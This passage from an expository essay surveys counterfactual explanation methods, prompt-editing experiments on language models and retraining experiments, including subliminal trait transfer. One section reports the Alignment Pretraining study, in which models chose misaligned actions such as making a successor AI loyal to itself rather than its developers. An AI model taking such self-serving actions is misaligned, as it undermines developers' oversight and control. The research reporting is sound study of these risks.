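Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) reimplemented the method in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* and divided it into three stages. First, the program sorts continuous features such as income into bins, finds conditions that often occur together in the data, and joins them into every valid rule it can. In a valid rule, the second and third parts concern the same features and differ in at least one value. Second, the program applies each rule to the refused applicants and runs the model on the results. Third, it selects a small set of rules,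 which Ley and colleagues limited to 20 rules, ten subgroups and seven conditions per rule.

In the final selection, a set of rules scores higher if it applies to more of the refused applicants, and lower if following it often fails to bring approval or if the changes are hard to make. Rawal and Lakkaraju use "coverage" for the number of people to whom at least one rule applies, and count the failures separately. In most later work, including *GLOBE-CE*, coverage is the share of people whose output changes.

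To measure cost, somebody has to decide how much harder it is to raise one's income than to open a bank account. Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking experts to compare features two at a time. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores:

pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which experts judged feature i harder to change than feature j, and βᵢ and βⱼ are the resulting costs. If three-quarters of the experts thought income was harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the cost for income would be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. A separate penalty grows with the size of the change, so a raise of $50,000 is penalized more than one of $5,000.

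The method sums both penalties over rules rather than people, so a rule that applies to 1,000 applicants counts the same as one with an equal penalty that applies to ten. It therefore produces a short list of options with a low total penalty, but a regulator who wants to know which group's changes carry the highest penalties would have to calculate them person by person.

AReS can also be very slow, because the number of candidate rules grows roughly with the cube of the number of conditions. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, Ley and colleagues generated 119,708 rules in 40 seconds but needed another 300 seconds to evaluate them all. The rules evaluated in the first five seconds worked for 84% of the refused borrowers, as many as the full set did. By discarding redundant rules early, they needed only five minutes to match results that had taken the original method 45 minutes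 on this dataset and over 18 hours on another. The original method also handled continuous features poorly, because using few bins made the changes unrealistic and using many made the search too slow.

### One direction and a different distance for each person

*GLOBE-CE* replaces fixed changes with a shared direction. If x is a person's original record and δ is the direction, the altered record is

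x′ = x + kδ,

where each person has their own k. In the example of the five applicants, δ is "more income" and the values of k are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20. That gives the last row of the table, with full coverage at the lowest possible cost.

Real models have many features, so the program first has to find a good direction. In the published experiments, it generated random directions of a fixed length and kept the one that would get the most people approved. It then varied k to find the shortest successful step for each person. One version kept three directions and let each person use whichever required the smallest change.

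Moving along a direction makes obvious sense for income but less for a category such as employment status. Computers often store a category as a row of zeros with a single one, for example (1, 0, 0) for part-time, (0, 1, 0) for full-time and (0, 0, 1) for self-employed. Suppose δ is (0.1, 0.8, 0.3), and the largest entry after the step determines the new category. A part-time worker's entries become 1 + 0.1k, 0.8k and 0.3k, so she becomes full-time once k exceeds about 1.43. A self-employed person becomes full-time once k exceeds 2. *GLOBE-CE* proves that, for any direction, a longer step adds further if-then rules that all lead to the same category. On German Credit, moving everyone to the same account status covered 81.2% of the refused borrowers at a cost of 1. Two further rules, about telephones and employment, raised coverage to 93.9% at an average cost of 1.12.

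The same experiments compared the method with AReS on four datasets. These are the results for neural networks, where changing a category or moving one-tenth of the way along a feature's range costs 1:

| Dataset | AReS: coverage | AReS: cost | GLOBE-CE: coverage | GLOBE-CE: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 51% | 2.31 | 66% | 1.53 |
| German Credit | 73% | 1.6 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Default Credit | 7.2% | 1.0 | 98.5% | 1.3 |
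| HELOC (home-secured credit) | 5.4% | 1.0 | 93% | 4.3 |

AReS seems to need smaller changes on the last two datasets only because its average leaves out more than nine-tenths of the people. AReS took between 101 and 9,999 seconds, while *GLOBE-CE* took less than eight. But the tests were a hard setting for AReS, because its designers built it to compare subgroups and the tests required a single summary of everyone, with no subgroups of interest.

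### Fewer actions, more groups and realistic results

Whether *GLOBE-CE* gives a short answer depends on how one counts. *GLANCE* (2024) treats every different step length as a separate action, and reports these results for a logistic regression model trained on HELOC:

| Method | Actions | Average cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLANCE | 3 | 1.38 | 100% |
| GLOBE-CE | 588 | 0.41 | 99.9% |
| A separate search for each person | 1,045 | 1.16 | 100% |

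(The separate searches should have been the cheapest. They were approximate, and evidently missed many of the nearest changes.)

To reduce the number of actions, GLANCE begins with many small clusters of similar people and finds changes that would work for the centre of each cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose people and changes are most alike. When only a few clusters remain, it keeps the best action from each, and everyone can use any of these actions. With a neural network on HELOC, the two versions of GLANCE achieved nearly full coverage with three actions, at average costs of 4.94 and 8.55. The cost for *GLOBE-CE* restricted to three step lengths was 18.58.

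Three actions are easier to publish as advice. For an audit, I would treat the 588 step lengths as data about one direction, since they measure how far each person is from approval. Grouping people under three actions loses some of that information, as the £3,000 and £20,000 rules did for the five applicants.

Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, treat local, group and global explanations as versions of the same problem. Person n's altered record is

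x′ₙ = xₙ + kₙ d_g(n),

where g(n) is the person's group and d_g(n) is that group's direction. With one group, this is the *GLOBE-CE* formula. With as many groups as people, it is an ordinary local search. Between those extremes, the program chooses the groups, directions and distances together, with a penalty for having too many groups. It needs a differentiable model, one for which it can calculate how a tiny change in the input affects the output. A further penalty applies when an altered record would be too unlikely among real records with the desired output, as estimated by another model trained on the data.

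Some inputs have no fixed list of features to change. A molecule, for example, is a graph of atoms and the bonds between them. *GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) explains graph classifiers with a small set of example graphs. It trains a network to generate, for each input graph, similar graphs that the classifier puts in the other class. A greedy procedure then repeatedly picks the generated graph that is close enough to the most inputs not yet covered. Closeness depends on how many atoms and bonds one would have to add, delete or alter.

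On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, 50 such examples covered 59.8% of the inputs, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier method. Coverage was 41.3% on a synthetic dataset and about 30% on two other sets of molecules, so most inputs in three of the four datasets had no example nearby. A looser definition of "nearby" would raise these percentages. The earlier method often proposed impossible molecules, such as one with six bonds on a carbon atom. Hu and Liu's generator mostly avoided this by learning from real molecules.

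### When one shared change fails

Researchers usually test their own methods on datasets and models they choose, which makes results hard to compare. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number. Ten of the methods are local, two are global and two work on groups. For classification, the benchmark uses logistic regression and a basic neural network, each trained on five different splits of the data. Its main measure is validity, the share of proposed changes that produce the target output. Validity equals coverage if every person gets a proposal.

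AReS had a validity of only 0.17 on Adult, a census dataset for predicting who has a high income. *GLOBE-CE* and GLANCE with a single group had perfect or nearly perfect validity in the main results. Because only one of the three global methods collapsed, the results support a narrower conclusion than the one Furman and colleagues draw, which is that rules for subgroups avoid a collapse that affects global rules. Unlike AReS, the other two global methods can move different people by different distances. The 0.17 may also partly reflect how the benchmark set up AReS, since it describes AReS as looking for one universal change, while the original method returns several rules for different subgroups.

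T-CREx, a group method that derives rules for regions of the input space, proposed small and realistic changes but had very low success rates in the benchmark.

The experiments in *Unifying Perspectives* offer a cleaner test, since they ran GLANCE on the same neural networks with one group and with several. The table gives validity, with the number of groups in brackets:

| Dataset | GLANCE, one group | GLANCE, several groups | GLOBE-CE | Unified method, one direction |
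|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 1.00 | 0.96 (2) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Digits | 0.30 | 1.00 (4) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| HELOC | 0.97 | 0.95 (10) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Law | 0.97 | 0.95 (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moons | 0.68 | 0.84 (3) | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Wine | 0.57 | 0.84 (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For GLANCE, dividing people or objects into groups helped a great deal on three of the six datasets and slightly hurt on the others. Digits, which consists of small images of handwritten numerals, is the most instructive case. *GLOBE-CE* failed on every image, yet the unified method found one direction that worked for all of them. A failed search for a shared change is therefore weak evidence that the model has no simple global pattern. (CEL also includes Digits, and its summary of near-perfect results for *GLOBE-CE* is hard to reconcile with the zero here.)

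### The average effect of a concept

All these methods start from a desired output and look for changes to the input that would produce it. A more direct way to find out how much a model relies on something in particular is to change that thing and measure the effect on the output. On an application form, this may mean altering one entry. But an image has no entry for "bicycle", so removing a bicycle from a photograph means altering thousands of pixels in the right way.

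Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

I is an image, and do(C = 1) means intervening to make the concept present while leaving all other concepts unchanged. The subscript g stands for the process that produces the images. Pasting the same picture of a car onto every street scene is one such process, and photographing real traffic is another. The same classifier can have a different CaCE for each process.

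The definition distinguishes features a classifier relies on from features that are only correlated with the class in its data. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They recoloured each test image and compared the outputs. With enough training data, the network gave the same prediction for both colours, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier method based on associations between concepts and classes, gave colour a score of 1.0, which wrongly suggested that the network relied on colour.

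Recolouring a bar is easy, but changing a single concept in a natural photograph is harder, so Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate pairs of images that differ in one concept. This network can pick up the same associations. If most of its training images with bicycles also contain cars, it may add cars along with a bicycle, and the measured effect of bicycles will then include the effect of cars.

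With text, people can write the altered inputs themselves. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, consists of short restaurant reviews and rewritten versions of them. The writers changed what a review says about the food, service, ambience or noise and left the rest alone, for example by turning a complaint about slow service into praise for fast service. Running a sentiment classifier on both versions shows how much that aspect affects its rating of the whole review. Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the rewritten reviews. Most did no better than a simple baseline that replaced the rewritten review with another real review that had the desired combination of aspects.

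An average effect does not distinguish between something that is needed for an output and something that is enough to produce it. LEWIS, a method that Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi published in 2021, gives separate scores for the two. For full-time work and loan approval, they are:

- **Necessity:** among approved full-time workers, the share whom the model would have refused had they worked part-time.
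- **Sufficiency:** among refused part-time workers, the share whom the model would have approved had they worked full-time.

Suppose the model approved 400 full-time workers and would have refused 100 of them if they had worked part-time. The necessity score is then 0.25. If the model refused 200 part-time workers and would have approved 120 of them if they had worked full-time, the sufficiency score is 0.60. Most approved full-time workers didn't need their full-time status to get a loan, but it would have been enough to get one for most refused part-time workers. Both scores can be calculated for everyone or for a subgroup, such as applicants under 30.

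### Unrealistic inputs and hidden opposites

One objection to all these experiments is that the altered inputs may never occur. A model's output for a part-time worker with full-time pay, or for a molecule that cannot exist, may reveal little about how it treats real cases. A model may also behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data.

How serious this is depends on the question. If a lender's model gives a different output when only the entry for race changes, then it uses that entry, however unusual the altered record is. Unusual records are a bigger problem for claims about how much an actual change of circumstances would help people. LEWIS addresses this with a causal diagram, a map of which features affect which others, so that going full-time also changes a person's hours and pay. Somebody has to supply the diagram, and a mistake in it can produce wrong scores. Human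 writers, as in CEBaB, avoid many absurdities but are expensive.

Requiring realistic results also changes what the experiment measures. In the experiments by Furman and colleagues on HELOC, the average distance from the original records to the counterfactuals was 0.16 with Wachter and colleagues' method and 0.47 with the unified method, used as a local search with the realism penalty. Every counterfactual reversed the output. The smaller figure is closer to the distance at which the model's output changes, while the larger one is the distance to a fairly typical approved record. An auditor who used the first measure for one lender and the second for another could easily mistake the difference in measures for a difference between the lenders.

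Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions, as in the earlier example where full-time status helped 80 applicants and harmed 30. CaCE has this weakness because it keeps the sign of each difference. For example, colouring a bar green might raise a network's score for "vertical" by 0.3 when the bar is on the left and lower it by 0.3 when the bar is on the right. With equal numbers of left and right bars, the CaCE would be zero, just as for a network that ignored colour. Effects did not cancel in this way in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, since predictions for individual pairs also stayed the same.

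When the altered inputs are available, it is easy to keep opposite changes from cancelling in an average. Researchers can report how many outputs rose and how many fell, or average the absolute changes. CEBaB scores explanation methods on each pair of reviews, so opposite errors do not cancel. When only the signed average is available, a value near zero shouldn't count as evidence that a model ignores the feature that was changed.

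### Editing prompts for a language model

A language model has an enormous number of possible inputs, and the same prompt can produce a different response each time. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated procedure for finding unexpected behaviours and testing explanations of them.

They began by collecting 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviours in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt and wrote a yes/no question to detect each one. It then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new responses each time. A third model applied the same yes/no question to every response, so that the rates before and after each edit were comparable. Finally, a judge scored how well the experiments supported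 the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters a and b reduced this to one of 30. The code worked as before, so Gemma's answer depended on the names. The names upper and lower, which also suggest a range, triggered the error too, while multiplier and offset suppressed it.

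Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to evaluate other kinds of explanation, reasoning that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict the effect of a new edit. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and, after filtering, 1,294 claims.

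A language model then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the conversation. In the others it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. The scores are the probability of ranking a randomly chosen true claim above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5:

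| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal relationship for only three. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies of models trained to hide an unusual behaviour, perhaps because such training leaves obvious traces.

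Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers. In one test, users gave their own opinion when asking for a moral judgment. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training on experiments with other prompts, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where there was one and in 9% of the cases where there wasn't. On exam questions with a hint about the answer, it predicted a change in 83% of the cases where there was one, but also in 53% of the cases where there wasn't. On a broader set of edits, a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted its behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen3-8B had special access to the causes of its own answers.

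The method is powerful because whether an edit changes the behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the explanation. But most of the evidence is about single prompts. The renaming experiment shows that parameter names mattered in this script, but estimating how often they mislead Gemma across all the code that people ask about would require a sample of such code. Another investigation went further by testing other prompts. One model had replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. The investigator found the same substitution in other MATLAB prompts it tried, but never with R or JavaScript.

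Karvonen and colleagues filtered for unexpected behaviours, then excluded those without a concrete cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. This makes the test of explanations fair, because nobody could reasonably predict the excluded cases. But the remaining behaviours are unusually easy to explain, and their frequency in the dataset does not show how often they occur in ordinary use. Removing the filters did not change the finding about the tools.

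### Dependence without a history

Input experiments can show that a model depends on something, and with a suitable population they can measure how much. They can't show how the dependence arose, as the example of the two banks with identical models illustrated. It is plausible that Gemma relies on the names max and min because they mark the ends of a range in most of the code it saw in training, but renaming the parameters tests only whether the names matter now. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly say that their explanations don't cover the training data behind a behaviour.

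The coloured bars show why it is risky to fill this gap by looking at the training data. Colour indicated the class in 90% of the images, yet the network did not rely on it. If another network trained on similar images had relied on colour, the cause might have been the association in the data, but also fewer images, a different architecture or an unlucky seed.

People can easily think of a likely cause in the training data for a model's behaviour, and so can language models. One model answered an English prompt in Russian, and earlier research traced this to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had been left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 without giving the cause and asked for its five best guesses. In all ten attempts, the faulty examples were among its first three. Editing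 the prompt could show which English prompts produce Russian responses, but not which guess was right. Testing that would require correcting the examples and training the model again.

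## Experiments that retrain the model with one ingredient changed

Retraining a model directly tests whether part of its training caused a behaviour, such as whether badly translated examples made it answer in Russian. This requires no theory of how training works, because researchers can train the counterfactual model and measure its behaviour.

One new model isn't enough, though, because a fault may come and go with the seed. Researchers need several runs with each version of the data, as the bank did when it wanted to know the effect of other records. The average result with the new data minus the average result with the old is the retraining effect. In the same notation, with m for the measured behaviour, the effects of changing the architecture from A to A′ and the training procedure from T to T′ are

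E_s[m(T(A′, D, s))] − E_s[m(T(A, D, s))]

E_s[m(T′(A, D, s))] − E_s[m(T(A, D, s))].

If the architecture stays the same, both versions can start from identical weights, which often makes the difference between them less noisy. Different architectures have different sets of weights, so using the same random seed does little to match the runs, and only averages over multiple runs are comparable.

### Swapping pronouns

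Language models learn to predict text from hundreds of billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers rarely publish all of this text, let alone the order in which a model received it. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published both for a family of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, or weights. They also released 154 saved copies of each model from different points in its training. Anyone can start from one of these copies, change the text that came next, and continue the training.

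Biderman and colleagues took models of four sizes at the point where 7% of training remained, then repeated the rest of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones and the text in its original order. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried changing the last 21%. They then used a test called WinoBias to measure how often each model preferred the stereotypical pronoun for an occupation. The preference weakened at every size, and in the largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, it reversed. Bias also fell on a second test, but those scores were so noisy that the researchers were unsure how reliable the test was.

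Only the pronouns changed, so the experiment rules out many explanations that a comparison of two different collections of text would leave open. It shows that the pronouns late in training affect the final bias, but not that an excess of masculine pronouns originally caused it. The altered text had mostly feminine pronouns rather than a balance, and training on such text can cancel a bias whatever its origin. Testing the origin would require training from the start on text with balanced pronouns.

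Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted version on two models from another family, OLMo 2. They altered only documents that mention an occupation for which the model showed a gender bias. They made the pronouns feminine for occupations the model associated with men, and masculine for those it associated with women. Each change reduced the corresponding bias in both models, so a general surplus of feminine pronouns could not explain the results.

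Nadkarni and colleagues also used retraining to study how models learn facts. Earlier research had found that models tend to know a fact, such as the capital of France, if "Paris" and "France" often appear together in the training text. To test whether the documents that contain both names are responsible, they picked out facts that a model had learned during a short stretch of training, replaced those documents with unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would be if the model always gave the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name removed the learning completely, but this meant replacing between 17% and 44% of all documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. The documents with both names therefore cause only part of the learning.

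They also found that repeating a stretch of training from the same saved copy, with the same data in the same order, gave slightly different models. They attribute this to how the computation is spread across many processors. A seed therefore doesn't quite determine a model, so the formula f = T(A, D, s) is an idealisation. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated every condition three or five times to allow for this variation.

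### Adding and removing text about AI

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a language model trained on them may behave the same way when it is told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

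They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. For example, an AI that is designing its successor could make the successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Some of the scenarios came from articles, and the invented documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and no invented documents corresponded to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

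| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook scenarios are the better test because each article scenario had thousands of invented documents about similar situations. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Both models had the same amount of invented text, so adding such text cannot by itself explain why one chose the misaligned action 40% of the time and the other 6%.

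Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, so their error bars show variation across question wordings, not across random seeds. A gap of 34 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be, especially since the textbook scenarios showed no rise.

The models then went through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The documents about badly behaved AI had increased misalignment before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one with ordinary text, with or without the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it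 easier for post-training to suppress.

### What training without a text involves

"Without the text about AI" may sound like a precise condition, but it leaves part of the experiment open. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the 500 billion tokens in the main stage of training. They could have dealt with the gap in at least three ways:

| Change | Different tokens available | Tokens processed in training |
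|---|---|---|
| None | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| Remove the text and stop sooner | 453.5 billion | 453.5 billion |
| Remove the text and repeat some of the rest | 453.5 billion | 500 billion |
| Remove the text and add new text on other subjects | 500 billion | 500 billion |

They chose to repeat some of the remaining text, so the difference between 45% and 31% is the combined effect of removing text about AI and repeating some other text. The repetition probably doesn't matter much here, but it could if more text were removed. The Pythia family includes a second set of models trained on data with near-duplicates removed, which reduced the dataset from 334 to 207 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues trained both sets on about 300 billion tokens, so the models with the smaller dataset went through it about one and a half times, while the others didn't quite finish theirs once. Comparing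 the two sets therefore measures the combined effect of removing duplicates and making a partial second pass through the data.

Every version changes something else as well. Stopping sooner shortens training, and adding new text introduces whatever that text teaches. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that removing many documents also changes how often ordinary words occur and which subjects dominate. The question "What if the model had not seen these web pages?" therefore has several answers, depending on what, if anything, replaces them. The solution is to include the replacement in the question, for example by asking "What if the model had seen other web pages in place of these?"

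The effect of retraining also depends on the criterion for removing text, so two teams could both say they had removed dangerous text and get different results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text that could teach them dangerous biology. Filtering with only a list of words removed slightly more of the dangerous knowledge than adding a second check by a language model, but it also did more damage to the models' general knowledge.

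Adding an ingredient can also change several things at once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes inserting short first-person reflections into ordinary training documents. Each reflection follows a set of written principles and comes after a special marker. If a model trained this way behaved better than one trained on the plain documents, the cause could be the principles, the first-person style, the marker or the additional text. To isolate the effect of the principles, one could compare it with a model trained on neutral reflections in the same style, with the same marker.

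### Transformers and recurrent networks

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied both the training data and the architecture to find out where in-context learning comes from. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the input, without any change to the model's weights. Large language models have this ability, although nobody designed their training to produce it. It could come from the transformer, the architecture behind most of these models, which can draw directly on any earlier part of its input. It could also come from the text used for training. Language is "bursty", meaning that a rare name may occur several times in one article and then not again for a long time.

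Chan and colleagues trained small models on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image without a label. In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight, so a model could find the label there. (A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the most common label would not work.) But every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could also memorise the labels. To find out which it had done, the researchers tested it on two new characters with randomly assigned labels. Memorised labels could not help in this test, and guessing gave 50% accuracy.

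Transformers learned in context better when more training sequences were bursty and when there were 1,600 different characters rather than 100, and they needed both conditions. Recurrent networks, an older type that processes its input one item at a time and carries forward a summary, never did better than guessing on the same data. The two types had the same number of layers and parameters, and the researchers tried many settings for each, with one run per setting. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning requires both the right architecture and the right data.

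Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 architectures in 1,512 training runs. No architecture learned in context without bursty sequences, which supports the conclusion about data. The results give less support to the conclusion about architecture, because all three types of recurrent network learned in context in their best runs when at least 90% of the sequences were bursty, and one type did so at 50%. The recurrent networks still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky settings. RetNet, a newer alternative to the transformer, succeeded in only two of 108 runs.

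A single success refutes the claim that recurrent networks cannot learn in context on this task, but no number of failures can prove it, because an untried setting might still work. The larger experiment did not refute the claim that recurrent networks learn in context less reliably than transformers.

Comparing architectures raises a version of the replacement problem. Training requires a learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step, and a rate that suits one architecture may be poor for another. Using the same rate for both may favour the architecture it suits better, but using the best rate for each changes the training procedure along with the architecture. Lee and colleagues report both the average over all the runs for an architecture and its best run. The average depends on which rates they tried, and the best run is a poor guide to what a typical run would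 produce.

### When the effect of the data has no single value

Suppose a company tests two architectures with its old and new training data, and averages over enough seeds to make chance negligible. These invented figures are the resulting failure rates on some task:

| | Old data | New data | Effect of the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Architecture 2 | 12% | 13% | +1 point |
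| Effect of moving from 1 to 2 | +2 points | −17 points | |

The new data raises the failure rate by 20 points in architecture 1, from 10% to 30%, and by 1 point in the other, from 12% to 13%. The average increase, 10.5 points, is wrong for both. The difference between the two increases, 19 points, is the interaction between data and architecture. Switching to another scale, such as ratios, would not remove the interaction. The range from 12% to 13% lies within the range from 10% to 30%, so the effect is larger in architecture 1 on any scale that keeps the failure rates in the same order.

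Now suppose the company used to run architecture 2 with the old data, and has switched to architecture 1 with the new data. Its failure rate has risen from 12% to 30%, and a manager asks how much of the 18-point rise is due to the data. One way to answer is to change one thing at a time:

| Order of changes | Due to data | Due to architecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | +1 | +17 | +18 |
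| Architecture first | +20 | −2 | +18 |
| Average of the two orders | +10.5 | +7.5 | +18 |

Depending on which ingredient is changed first, the data accounts for almost none of the rise or for more than all of it. The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It treats the two ingredients alike, and their shares always add up to the total rise. But it is a convention for dividing the rise, and doesn't predict what would happen if the company changed either ingredient.

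The manager's question has a unique answer if the two ingredients don't interact, or if she asks about a specific change. For example, she might ask whether going back to the old data would help now. Under architecture 1, it would lower the failure rate by 20 points. The table also has an entry for changing only the architecture, if she wants to know whether the company should have done that instead.

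Interactions this strong do occur. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a transformer modelled on Llama 2 showed a strong tendency to learn in context when half the sequences were bursty, while one modelled on GPT-2 needed 90% to do so consistently. Going from half to 90% therefore made a much bigger difference to the GPT-2-style transformer. Chan and colleagues' original result, taken at face value, is an extreme case. Only a transformer trained on the right data learns in context, so removing either the transformer or the data removes the whole ability. In that sense each is responsible for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 200%.

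### The starting weights

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The starting weights are then an ingredient the developers choose rather than set at random. Research on subliminal learning suggests that these weights can determine what a model learns from its data.

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment. A language model, the "teacher", is told in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the "student", is fine-tuned on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, although a human reader would find nothing about cats in the numbers.

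Cloud and colleagues did not find this between models that had started from different random weights, and they offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a little extra training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix showing how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher or away from it, we multiply the movement by δ:

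δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the inputs. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, and the student may also pick up the teacher's preference for cats. If the student had started from other weights, the two models' outputs would differ for many reasons unrelated to δ, and this guarantee would not hold.

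The argument explains why sharing starting weights can be enough for transfer, but doesn't prove that it is necessary. Experiments with two unrelated models have had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals and reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and several rates fell. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model learned from the same million number sequences, written by another copy of the Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

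"Different models" differ in many ways at once, so none of these comparisons isolates the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the possibilities using models from the Pythia family and others. For each combination, they trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and compared them with control students, whose numbers came from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and by how much the probability of naming it typically exceeded that of a matched control among those students:

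| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median difference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

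Few students would beat every control by chance, and in every row many more did. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, though they clearly help in Pythia. In a separate experiment with OLMo models, sharing the training text seemed to help slightly more than sharing the starting weights. The effect sizes call for some caution because the medians leave out students that didn't beat every control, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged their general language ability.

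Tang and colleagues also found a mistake in a set of Pythia models that an earlier project had released. The models were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but they all had the same ones, so Tang and colleagues had to train new models. Anyone who had used the released set to test the effect of starting weights could have concluded that starting weights don't matter.

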